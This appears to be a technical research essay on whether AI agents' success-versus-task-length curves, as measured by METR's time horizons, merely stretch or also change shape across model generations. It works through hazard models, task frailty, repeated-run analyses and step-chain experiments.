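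Suppose each doubling of human time raises difficulty by 0.6 in log-odds, which is METR's average slope, but by only 0.1 between 2 and 30 minutes. The 0.1 is invented, but it gives the kind of flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. Agents D, E and F have 50% horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours.

| Agent | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks | h80 | h50 | h20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
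| D | 50% | 42% | 9% | 26 s | 3 min | 1 h 41 min |
| E | 58% | 50% | 12% | 38 s | 30 min | 2 h 29 min |
| F | 91% | 88% | 50% | 1 h | 5 h | 25 h |

A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so agent E needs an advantage of only 0.33 in log-odds over agent D, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.4. Agent F needs an advantage of 1.99 over E, which multiplies the odds by 7.3, but the two gaps would look the same on METR's chart.

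No single stretch factor describes either step. From D to E, h50 grows tenfold, but h80 and h20 grow only 1.5-fold. From E to F, h50 and h20 grow tenfold, while h80 crosses the flat stretch and grows 96-fold. Dividing each agent's times by its own h50 would give three different shapes, although all three agents follow the same rule.

If this model is right, success depends on the distance between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty in the same way across generations. But the curve of success against human time changes shape whenever part of it passes through the flat stretch.

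For recent agents, this matters little around the 50% horizon. Agent F's h50 and h80 both lie above 30 minutes, where f is straight, and further gains would rescale that part of its curve almost exactly. It matters more at high reliability. A log-logistic curve with the same average slope and a 5-hour horizon has an h99 of about 90 seconds, but Agent F's is 9 seconds because the tasks it completes 99% of the time lie on the far side of the flat stretch.

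### What METR's chart may be measuring

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities a_j from their second model, rescaled to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly better than the same model's own time horizons did. METR's straight-line fit uses an agent's results at every length, so a flat stretch has only a small effect on the estimated ability. But that estimate is a true time horizon only if f is straight. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if it isn't, the estimates are still a useful measure of ability but shouldn't be called time horizons.

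METR's change of task suite shows that time is only loosely related to ability in this range. On the 1.0 suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a ratio of 16. On the 1.1 suite, the horizons were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 59. The stretch factor between two fixed agents can therefore more than triple when the tasks change. METR attributes such changes in horizon mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. A flat success curve in this range would help explain the size of GPT-4's drop, because a small change in success rates would then move the 50% crossing a long way.

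### Does the bend stay in the same place?

The argument against pure rescaling depends on the flat stretch staying between 2 and 30 minutes for every agent. If progress stretched the whole curve, the flat stretch would move with it. For example, if the flat stretch ran from 2 to 30 minutes for an agent with a 4-minute horizon, it would run from 2.5 to about 37 hours for an agent with a 5-hour horizon, which is 75 times as long.

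For the strongest agents, Nguyen and Fithian's fits are nearly straight over those lengths and match the observed success rates about as well as the straight-line model does. This counts somewhat against a moving bend, but the test is weak because METR has few tasks that long. It is also hard to confirm that a strong agent's bend has stayed at 2 to 30 minutes, because its success rate there is already near 100%. Agent F's success rate falls only from 91% to 88% over a tenfold increase in length.

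Nguyen and Fithian show that a shared curve with a bend beats a shared straight line when the line or curve shifts up or down for each agent. They did not fit the rival model, in which all agents share a flexible curve that shifts sideways, so their results do not show that shifting up or down beats shifting sideways.

### A shared slope can win without being true

Cross-validation measures prediction accuracy, and a slightly wrong slope can predict better than a noisy estimate of the right one. As a rough rule, a shared slope predicts better if the agents' true slopes differ from their average by less than the error in estimating each one. METR's usual error bars imply a standard error of about 17% in the slope, β. If two agents had true slopes 17% below and 17% above average, a shared slope would therefore predict about as well as separate ones, even though the agents' ratios of h50 to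 h99 would be about 580 and 90.

Barry's pooling result is somewhat stronger evidence. If the true slopes varied as much as that, the best predictions should have come from pulling each slope about halfway to the average. His predictions kept improving until every model had the same slope, so the real variation is probably smaller. But Barry gives no margin of error for the comparison, and the last steps towards a common slope may have made little difference.

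Neither study tested the most relevant alternative, a slope that changes steadily as agents improve. Separate slopes for 26 agents add 25 parameters, most of which may fit noise, while a steady trend adds only one. A shared slope could therefore predict better than separate slopes even if β really drifted from 0.87 to 0.70.

Some people have read a trend into the fitted slopes. A commentator in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* projected a trend from the slopes of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models. In logistic regression the log of h50 is a_j/β_j, so if β_j fell steadily to zero while a_j stayed positive, the horizon would become infinite on a finite date. The commentator called the trend noisy and preferred to extrapolate the horizons themselves.

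The growth of h50 is not evidence about whether models share one shape, because the trend can be reproduced without knowing which tasks each model failed. *How to game the METR plot* recovered the exponential trend using only each model's overall success rate and an assumed constant slope of 0.7.

### Weak and strong agents face different tests

Comparing slopes across model generations also means comparing different sets of tasks. In METR's original suite, the tasks informative about one generation overlap little with those informative about another, as the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report show.

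| Model | SWAA (1–30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | counted as 0% | counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

GPT-2's slope comes almost entirely from single-step SWAA questions, many of them multiple choice. METR could not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks and counted it as failing them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets every SWAA question right, so its slope depends on HCAST and RE-Bench. Because the two slopes come from different kinds of test, a match could be a coincidence and a difference could be due to the tests.

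GPT-3.5 is the extreme case. It passes nearly everything in SWAA and almost nothing in HCAST, and the suite has few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes, so its curve drops almost entirely within that gap. The steepest slope among Hilton's 14 fits, 1.13, belonged to an early GPT-3.5 model. That slope may reflect the difference between the two collections more than the model itself.

METR also timed people differently on the two collections. Its own staff answered the SWAA questions in a web app, with a clock that started after they had read the general instructions. Contractors did the HCAST tasks, and their times include reading the instructions. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

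This overhead might help explain the flat stretch, but only if it varies between tasks. If instructions take two minutes to read for some tasks and ten for others, recorded time tracks the work less closely, and the curve flattens. A fixed overhead would have the opposite effect. If reading always took five minutes, tasks with one and ten minutes of real work would be recorded as six and fifteen minutes. Difficulty would then seem to rise more steeply, because a tenfold difference in work would appear as a 2.5-fold difference in time.

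Some checks suggest that the results do not depend much on SWAA. Barry found that dropping it changed the horizons by less than 10%. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* refitted the straight line relating task length to the success rate averaged over all models. Without SWAA, the drop in success rate per doubling of length rose only from 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points. The R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but one of the original study's authors replied that a narrower range of lengths would lower it in any case. These checks cover only the horizons and the average over models, so they do not show whether weak and strong agents would have the same slope on the same kind of task.

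### The test that nobody has published

Barry's study and Nguyen and Fithian's both compare prediction errors, but neither reports a formal test of whether slopes differ between agents. No such test of METR's data appears to have been published. Nguyen and Fithian give confidence intervals for how much their flexible models improve on the shared slope, but not for how much the shared slope improves on separate ones. METR still fits each agent separately for its published horizons.

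Such a test should account for repeated runs and related tasks, and it should measure slopes against difficulty instead of log time. The flat stretch makes a straight line too shallow for agents whose horizons fall within it, so a test on log time could find different slopes even if every agent followed Nguyen and Fithian's model exactly. With f in the model, one extra parameter that lets the slope rise or fall with ability would be enough to look for a drift. Fitting that parameter separately to SWAA and HCAST would show whether any drift comes from the agents or from the change of test.

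## Is the shape a property of the agents or of the mix of tasks?

Even a perfectly measured slope would depend both on how the agent fails at a single task and on how much the tasks differ, because the success curve pools tasks that vary in difficulty as well as length. Ord took a κ below 1 for every model as a sign that the hazard falls during a task, but a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same fits even if the hazard stayed constant during each task.

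### How two constant hazards pool into a falling one

Former prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows that this can happen even if no individual's risk falls. Suppose there are two groups of former prisoners, each with a constant risk of reoffending, and one group's risk is six times the other's. Most of the high-risk group soon reoffends, so the people who are still free years later come mainly from the low-risk group, and the overall rate falls towards that group's rate.

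The same arithmetic works for tasks. The table below uses Vaupel and Yashin's illustrative numbers as hazards per minute of human time. At every task length, 80% of tasks are hard, with a hazard of 0.06 per minute, and 20% are easy, with a hazard of 0.01.

| Task length | Success on hard kind | Success on easy kind | Pooled success | Share of successes that are on the hard kind | Pooled hazard per minute |
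|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.050 |
| 10 minutes | 55% | 90% | 62% | 71% | 0.045 |
| 30 minutes | 17% | 74% | 28% | 47% | 0.034 |
| 1 hour | 3% | 55% | 13% | 17% | 0.018 |
| 2 hours | 0.1% | 30% | 6% | 1% | 0.010 |

The pooled hazard falls almost fivefold, although neither kind of task has a falling hazard. A Weibull curve drawn through the pooled success rates at ten minutes and one hour has a κ of 0.81, within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models.

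This result assumes the same mix of tasks at every length. If a larger share of the long tasks were the hard kind, the pooled curve would fall faster, and its hazard might not decline.

The term frailty comes from a 1979 paper on human mortality by Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard. Ord noted the problem in a footnote to the 2025 essay in which he proposed the half-life model. Some tasks, he wrote, may be easier than others per minute. Averaging their exponential curves would then give a thicker tail, and the hazard would appear to decline even if it were constant for every task. Ord does not return to this explanation in the 2026 post in which he gave up the constant hazard.

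### How much do tasks of the same length differ?

GPT-5's results suggest that its chance of success varies a great deal between tasks near its horizon. If every task had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of them. Instead, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks and failed in all six on about another third.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole suite. For 83% of the pairings of an agent with a task, every run had the same result. Their baseline curves predict about 60% if runs are independent and length alone sets the chance of success. (The prediction is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.)

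Frailty depends on the agent as well as the task. One of Nguyen and Fithian's models gives each task a single difficulty for all agents, but they still had to allow for extra agreement between an agent's runs on the same task, because the agent's general ability and the task's general difficulty don't fully determine the agent's results. A task that is unusually hard for one agent can be ordinary for another. A new AI model could therefore change the spread of frailty even if METR didn't change any tasks.

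### What one curve leaves open

Zhao worked out how much a success curve can reveal about individual tasks. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of success on a task of human time t is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

Here s is a scale common to all tasks, and Z is the frailty of the particular task. The exponent k is the within-task shape. As with κ, the hazard falls when k is below 1 and rises when it is above 1, but k describes a single task. The model assumes that Z has the same distribution at every task length.

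Averaging over Z gives the success curve. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, but not from a smaller k. The same holds for a Weibull curve, with κ in place of β.

k cannot be lower than β. On the shortest tasks, the pooled failure rate shrinks in proportion to t^β, while the failure rate on each individual task shrinks in proportion to t^k. If k were below β, failures on short enough tasks would be more common than the pooled curve allows. But k has no upper limit, because differences between tasks flatten the pooled curve. A steep curve on each task and a wide spread of difficulty can produce the same pooled curve as a gentle curve and a narrow spread.

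We can calculate how wide the spread has to be. In Zhao's model, the logarithm of the time to failure on a task is

log T = log s + (log E − log Z)/k

where E is a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The variance of log E is π²/6, and a log-logistic curve requires log T to have a variance of π²/(3β²). The difference must come from Z:

Var(log Z) = k² · π²/(3β²) − π²/6

The table applies this to three agents with the same success curve, with β = 0.8. It gives the spread as a factor of task length. A factor of 5 means a task one standard deviation harder than average, on a log scale, is as hard for the agent as an average task five times as long.

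| k | Hazard during a task | Spread of difficulty | Two runs both succeed at h50 | At least one of three runs succeeds at h50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 5.0 | 33% | 75% |
| 1 | Constant | 6.5 | 36% | 70% |
| 2 | Rises | 8.8 | 43% | 60% |

No number of single runs could distinguish these agents. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and enough variation between them, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53. So the result that persuaded Ord, a κ below 1 for every model, sets only a minimum for k.

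The curve shows whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks only when β is above 1, because k must then also be above 1 and the hazard must rise. Since h50/h80 is 4^(1/β), β is above 1 when h50 is less than four times h80. Among the published horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was below 4, and it was only slightly below.

### Why repeated runs help

Running an agent twice on the same task exposes it to that task's risk twice. In Zhao's model, if the two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

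p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

This is the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

where S₂ is the share of tasks on which both runs succeed. If each unit on the time axis is a doubling of task length, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve moved left by 1/k. An analyst can measure that gap and read off k.

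If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length doubles the total risk, so the gap between the curves is exactly one doubling. If the hazard rises during a task, doubling the length more than doubles the risk, so two short runs are safer than one long one and the gap is smaller than one doubling. This reasoning doesn't depend on the Weibull form. Zhao proves that the gap is at least one doubling at every length whenever the average hazard never increases with time.

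By the earlier estimate, two GPT-5 runs both succeed on about 42% of tasks near its horizon. Combined with the β of 0.81 implied by its published horizons, this gives a rough k of 1.7. But small errors in the 42% would change k a lot. At 36%, the hazard would be constant, and at 45%, k would be 2.8.

Zhao also describes a preprint in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría analyzed four runs per task. On average across models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time. In Zhao's model that ratio equals 4^(1/k), so k is about 1.6.

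### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the two-run method to both of METR's public data sets, covering 33 models on the 1.0 suite and 20 on the 1.1 suite, each with at least 60 tasks that METR had run more than once. A 95% interval for 1/k entirely above one would indicate that an agent's hazard falls. Zhao found no such interval in any version of the main analysis, but treats this as a failure to detect falling hazards rather than as evidence against them.

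A rising hazard would put the whole interval below one. Zhao counted how often this happened among the leading agents, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

| Data used | 1.0 suite | 1.1 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
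| Only tasks with estimated human times | None usable | 0 of 6 |

Comparing runs across batches guards against overestimating k. If a server fault ruins several runs launched together, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and k comes out too high. Zhao compared runs launched together with runs launched apart and found no excess agreement on the 1.1 suite (a correlation of −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09). The extra correlation would have to be between 0.26 and 0.65, depending on the agent, to bring the leading agents' estimates down to a constant hazard. On the 1.0 suite, the data for the leading agents were too noisy to rule out a correlation that large, so the result for that suite depends on pairs from different batches.

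The source of the human times is a bigger problem. On the 1.1 suite, nine of the ten leading agents appear to have rising hazards when the analysis includes every task, but none do when it includes only the tasks that METR timed people on. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates themselves also move. Across all eligible agents, the median 1/k is 0.66 for the whole suite, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. These correspond to a k of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.0. (Only 13 of the 20 agents had enough tasks with estimated times.)

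Both subsets give a higher 1/k than the whole suite, so pooling two different groups of tasks may have created some of the apparent rise in hazard. Zhao lists errors in the human times and the changing mix of tasks as possible explanations but doesn't establish either.

Random errors in the measured times could also have the opposite effect, because they inflate 1/k, which hides a rising hazard. When Zhao used Barry's estimates of the size of these errors to correct for them, the median 1/k of the leading agents fell from 0.52 to 0.43. But this correction is too large if the true times scatter randomly around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert gives the same rough estimate for several tasks.

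*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it also uses METR's repeated runs, but it estimates the whole distribution of frailty without assuming its form. After the correction for frailty, the Weibull shapes rise above one.

The paper's agreement with Zhao is weaker evidence than a result from new data would be, because both analyses use METR's runs and assume that difficulty doesn't depend on length. Zhao also tested the paper's estimator on simulated data. It tended to overestimate k, and its intervals missed the true value in two of four runs.

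The two analyses undermine the claim that hazards decline within tasks, because differences between tasks are enough to explain the falling pooled hazard. Their evidence that hazards rise is much weaker, and on the newer suite it disappears when the analysis keeps only measured human times.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

Differences between tasks also make an 80% horizon harder to interpret. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, analysed METR's results with an item-response model, the kind that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from questions of unequal difficulty. In this model, a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, with a random amount added for each task.

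Moss can use this model to define an 80% horizon in two ways. The typical horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The two definitions agree at 50%, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate by as much as unusually easy ones raise it. They differ at 80%, because an easy task can raise the success rate by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by nearly 80.

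For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR's figures describe typical tasks and therefore overstate 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

Two people who work with METR disputed this in the comments. Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, so its horizon is closer to a marginal horizon. Moss accepted that METR's method doesn't measure typical horizons, but doubted that it measures marginal ones either.

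The other commenter, a statistician, had built a similar model and found marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The disagreement probably came, again, from the tasks without measured times. Moss used a single spread for all tasks, so errors in the experts' estimates counted as real differences in difficulty. The statistician treated tasks with measured and estimated times separately and calculated horizons only from the measured ones.

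Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on short tasks also count against Moss's marginal figure. An 80% horizon of 48 seconds implies that it would fail nearly a fifth of 30-second tasks, but it answered every SWAA question correctly. SWAA's single-step questions may be easier than other tasks of that length, but the gap between the implied and actual failure rates is large.

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task usually knows roughly how long the task is but not how hard it is for that kind of agent, so the marginal horizon is the useful one, and METR's curve approximates it. In Moss's analysis, the spread between tasks has a large effect on the fitted shape. This matters for the rescaling hypothesis because if newer tasks vary more in difficulty, or have less accurate recorded times, the marginal curve becomes flatter even if the agent's curve on typical tasks keeps its shape.

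### The same agents on two suites

We can examine this effect directly because METR changed its task suite, and four of the leading agents in Zhao's analysis appear in both data sets. The values below are the inverses of Zhao's estimates.

| Agent | β, 1.0 suite | β, 1.1 suite | k, 1.0 suite | k, 1.1 suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
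| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The average slope fell from 1.01 to 0.84, a drop of 17%, with no new generation of models. That is nearly as large as the drift from 0.87 to 0.70 that could have gone unnoticed in the published fits. The change in tasks is the obvious explanation, but most of the runs in the newer data set are also new, and Zhao gives no intervals for the slopes. The estimates of k are even less precise, with an interval from 1.7 to 26 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 1.0 suite.

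These slopes are best compared with each other rather than with METR's, because Zhao selects and weights tasks differently. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the 1.0 suite, Zhao's choices give a slope of 1.0, while METR's published horizons imply 0.59.

The shape therefore describes how agents fail on a particular suite of tasks, and a wider or narrower spread of difficulty could change every agent's β.

### When a stretch on every task stretches the whole curve

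Suppose that a new agent handles every task as well as its predecessor would handle a task of the same frailty that is c times shorter. If k and the distribution of Z are the same for both agents, then

S_new(t) = average of exp(−Z · (t/(c·s))^k) = S_old(t/c)

This extends the earlier result for constant hazards to any k. A pure stretch on every task gives a pure stretch of the pooled curve.

Proportional hazards (PH) does not carry over from individual tasks to the pooled curves in the same way. Agents A and B from the earlier tables could each have a constant hazard on every task, with hazards exponentially distributed across tasks and B's always a quarter of A's. Their pooled hazards would still get closer on longer tasks, because A's successes there come mostly from the easiest tasks, while B still completes harder ones. An analyst testing the pooled curves would reject PH even though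 it held exactly on every task.

A pure stretch of the pooled curve also does not imply a pure stretch on each task. If an older agent has k = 0.8, a newer one has k = 2, and both have β = 0.8, METR's chart would show only a longer horizon, and a test for different slopes would detect no difference. Yet the older agent's hazard would fall as it works through a task, while the newer agent's would rise. Given three attempts at a task at the horizon, the older agent would succeed at least once 75% of the time and the newer one 60%, so retries would have become less valuable.

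For β to stay at 0.8 during such a change, the spread of difficulty would have to widen from a factor of 5.0 to 8.8. Nothing in Zhao's model makes the two changes cancel, so a steady β more likely means that both k and the spread have stayed roughly the same. This is an argument from simplicity, though, and METR's slopes are too imprecise to rule out a partial cancellation.

In Zhao's estimates, 1/k falls as agents' horizons grow, which hints that k may be rising. On the 1.1 suite, the median 1/k is 0.66 for all 20 agents (k ≈ 1.5) and 0.52 for the ten leading ones (k ≈ 1.9). Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the hazard rises more steeply within tasks for stronger agents.

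Zhao declines to interpret this trend because it could come from where the tasks fall on each agent's curve. The estimator assumes that the curve is log-logistic. If that is slightly wrong, the error can bias the estimates differently for weak and strong agents, as it can bias fitted slopes. Comparing agents over the same range of success rates would help separate a real trend from this bias.

### What the end of a task can't reveal about its beginning

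We can estimate k in Zhao's model from repeated runs, but k describes the hazard during a run only if the first part of a long task is as hard as the same steps done alone. METR's data cannot confirm this prefix assumption, because each task has only one length and each run has only a final result.

Agent A completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Under the prefix assumption, 80% of its runs on four-hour tasks are still on course after the first 15 minutes, and a quarter of those succeed. But the longer tasks might also be harder from the start, perhaps because they come with longer instructions and more files. In that case, only 40% of runs might still be on course after 15 minutes, with half of those succeeding, which gives the same 20% success rate.

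Zhao proves that this problem is general. If an agent's chance of completing a task never rises as the task gets longer, a single survival curve can always fit the final success rates, as if each task were the opening of the next longer one. A model that satisfies the prefix assumption then fits the data exactly, whatever happened early in the long tasks. More runs or a better estimator would not help distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same results for every set of runs.

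Final results can show that the assumption is false only if no model that satisfies it could have produced them, as when the success rate is higher on longer tasks. Repeated runs can reveal some less obvious cases. Suppose an agent always completes half of the short tasks, never completes the other half, and has a 50% chance on every long task. Its average success rate is 50% at both lengths. But if the long tasks began like the short ones, half of them would be impossible for the agent. Two runs per task would expose the contradiction, because both runs would succeed on 50% of the short tasks but only 25% of the long ones.

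The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve gives an indirect reason to doubt the assumption. In the earlier illustration, agent E completed 58% of three-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks. If both results came from a single process, 42% of runs would fail in the first three minutes and only another 8% in the next 27. It is more plausible that METR's three-minute and 30-minute tasks are different kinds of work than that agents almost stop failing after the third minute.

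If longer tasks are harder from the start, the estimated k will be too high. Suppose the hazard is constant within each run but doubles each time task length quadruples. Total risk then grows as length to the power 1.5, with 1 coming from longer exposure and 0.5 from greater difficulty. An analyst using only final results would report a k of 1.5, which is the median Zhao found on the 1.1 suite. The anonymous ICLR paper derives the same kind of sum and acknowledges that METR's data can't separate its parts. In Zhao's own experiments, two open models made more mistakes on the same early steps when those steps belonged to a longer task.

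An evaluator can test the rescaling hypothesis without the prefix assumption. But to explain why the shape stays the same, the evaluator has to separate the hazard within a run from the extra difficulty of long tasks. This requires recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, on tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps.

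## How does the risk of failure change within a single run?

Zhao ran experiments of this kind with chains of small calculations. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of coefficients, and has to write out x₁, x₂ and so on, where

x_k = a_k · x_(k−1) + b_k

Zhao's program chose the coefficients so that every value lies between 0 and 9, and a script checked every step. A 24-step chain is the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain, so under the prefix assumption, a model should get those steps right equally often at both lengths.

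### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao ran three experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and one on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs per chain at each length. Zhao fixed the main tests before seeing the results, though the evidence for this is Zhao's own dated files rather than a public registry.

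| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Fall in accuracy on the shared first steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7–20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8–18.4) |
| Replication, developer's recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3–17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1–14.1) |
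| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0–36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Accuracy on those first 24 steps was lower in the longer task for 65 of the 100 chains and higher for 17.

Under the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B made most of its extra errors in the longer task just before the point where the short task would have ended. Its accuracy was not measurably lower in the longer task by step 6, but it was two points lower by step 18 and 12.8 points lower by step 24. Among runs still correct after 18 steps, 1.8% failed in the next six if the task ended at step 24. If the task continued to step 48, 13.4% failed on the same six steps, about seven times the rate.

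A longer chain needs longer lists of coefficients and requires more answers. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the model 48-step lists but asked for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for more answers lowered it by 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero, and the extra sentence telling the model where to stop seemed to raise it by 3.3 points. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and the extra answers by 11.4. Part of the 11.4-point loss came from runs with no readable answer, which made up 69 of the 800 runs at length 96. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total fall would still have been at least 22.8 points.

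The longer lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than the files and instructions in a long software task would add. They also made the model's output 1.42 times as long, so the cause could be harder lookups or longer reasoning. Zhao checked whether first errors looked like slips to a neighbouring list entry. Of 1,066 errors, 727 matched an entry one or two places away, but 402 also matched an entry five or six places away, so many of the matches are probably coincidences.

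### Risk also rises during the run

If a chain's hazard never rises, its second half is at least as safe as its first. A model with a 90% chance of getting the first half right would then have at least an 81% chance of getting the whole chain right. Zhao tested this on runs of a single length, which avoids the prefix assumption. On Qwen3-8B, success over the full 48 steps fell short of the minimum implied by first-half success by 50 to 63 percentage points on average. On gpt-oss-20b, over 96 steps, the shortfall was 13 points. Differences between chains can't explain the shortfalls, because they make a pooled hazard fall. The hazard must therefore rise on some chains, though not necessarily on most.

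The later steps weren't harder in themselves. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate in each block of six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task.

These data also show that estimates based only on final results can be far off. Using the same estimator for the within-task shape, k, Zhao got 7.45 from whether whole chains of different lengths succeeded, but 4.20 from the steps within 48-step runs. In simulations that satisfied the prefix assumption, a gap this clear appeared in one of 240 attempts. Zhao's k of about 1.9 for leading agents on METR's newer suite may be too high for the same reason, though the chains can't show by how much.

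An earlier pilot used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Of its 148 failures, 68 began at move 32, where the model misapplied a rule. A difficulty tied to one step would stay at that step as models improve, but under a pure rescaling the cluster of failures would shift later. Zhao didn't compare successive models on the puzzle.

### What larger and reasoning models change

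*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes on a task whose only difficulty is its length. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

If accuracy per step stayed constant during a run, as in Ord's half-life model, raising it from 99% to 99.9% would lengthen the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. The paper uses this result to answer people who infer from short benchmarks that progress is slowing.

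However, accuracy per step fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so the decline was not caused by one early error making every later answer wrong.

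To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of each model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will follow a record of mistakes with more mistakes. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone also lowered accuracy.

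Larger models lost less accuracy as runs got longer. When the history contained only correct answers, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But they still self-conditioned, making more errors when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models didn't self-condition when they wrote out their reasoning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whatever the history contained, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the history also helped models that don't reason, but telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results.

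In a task that ends at the first error, self-conditioning cannot affect the failure curve, because the history contains no errors until then. Only the damage from length can make the hazard of a first error rise. If larger models remove that damage, their hazard becomes flatter, k moves towards 1, and the curve changes shape as well as scale. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments against a pure stretch, although "nearly perfect" accuracy can hide a large relative change in the hazard. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.5% is hard to see on a chart but multiplies the hazard by five.

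In tasks where an agent can recover from mistakes, as in most real work, self-conditioning makes an early mistake more likely to spread and harder to repair. In the recovery model that Wang and colleagues describe, better recovery flattens the success curve relative to its own 50% horizon, so the move to reasoning models should have flattened agents' curves. METR's fits show no obvious sign of this. The ratio of h50 to h80 was 5.5 for both GPT-4, which predates reasoning models, and GPT-5. But those ratios are too noisy to reveal a moderate change, and other improvements may have steepened the curves.

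Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They acknowledge that wrong steps are hard to identify in such tasks.

### Success curves for repetitive tasks

Zhao borrowed the wording of the chain task from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, who derive a whole success curve from a theory of how errors build up. In their account, each token the model processes adds a little noise to its internal state, and the model gives a wrong answer when the total noise crosses a threshold. If the noise can push the answer in q independent directions, and its typical size grows in proportion to the length c of the task, then

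accuracy = P( χ²_q < q / (r · c²) )

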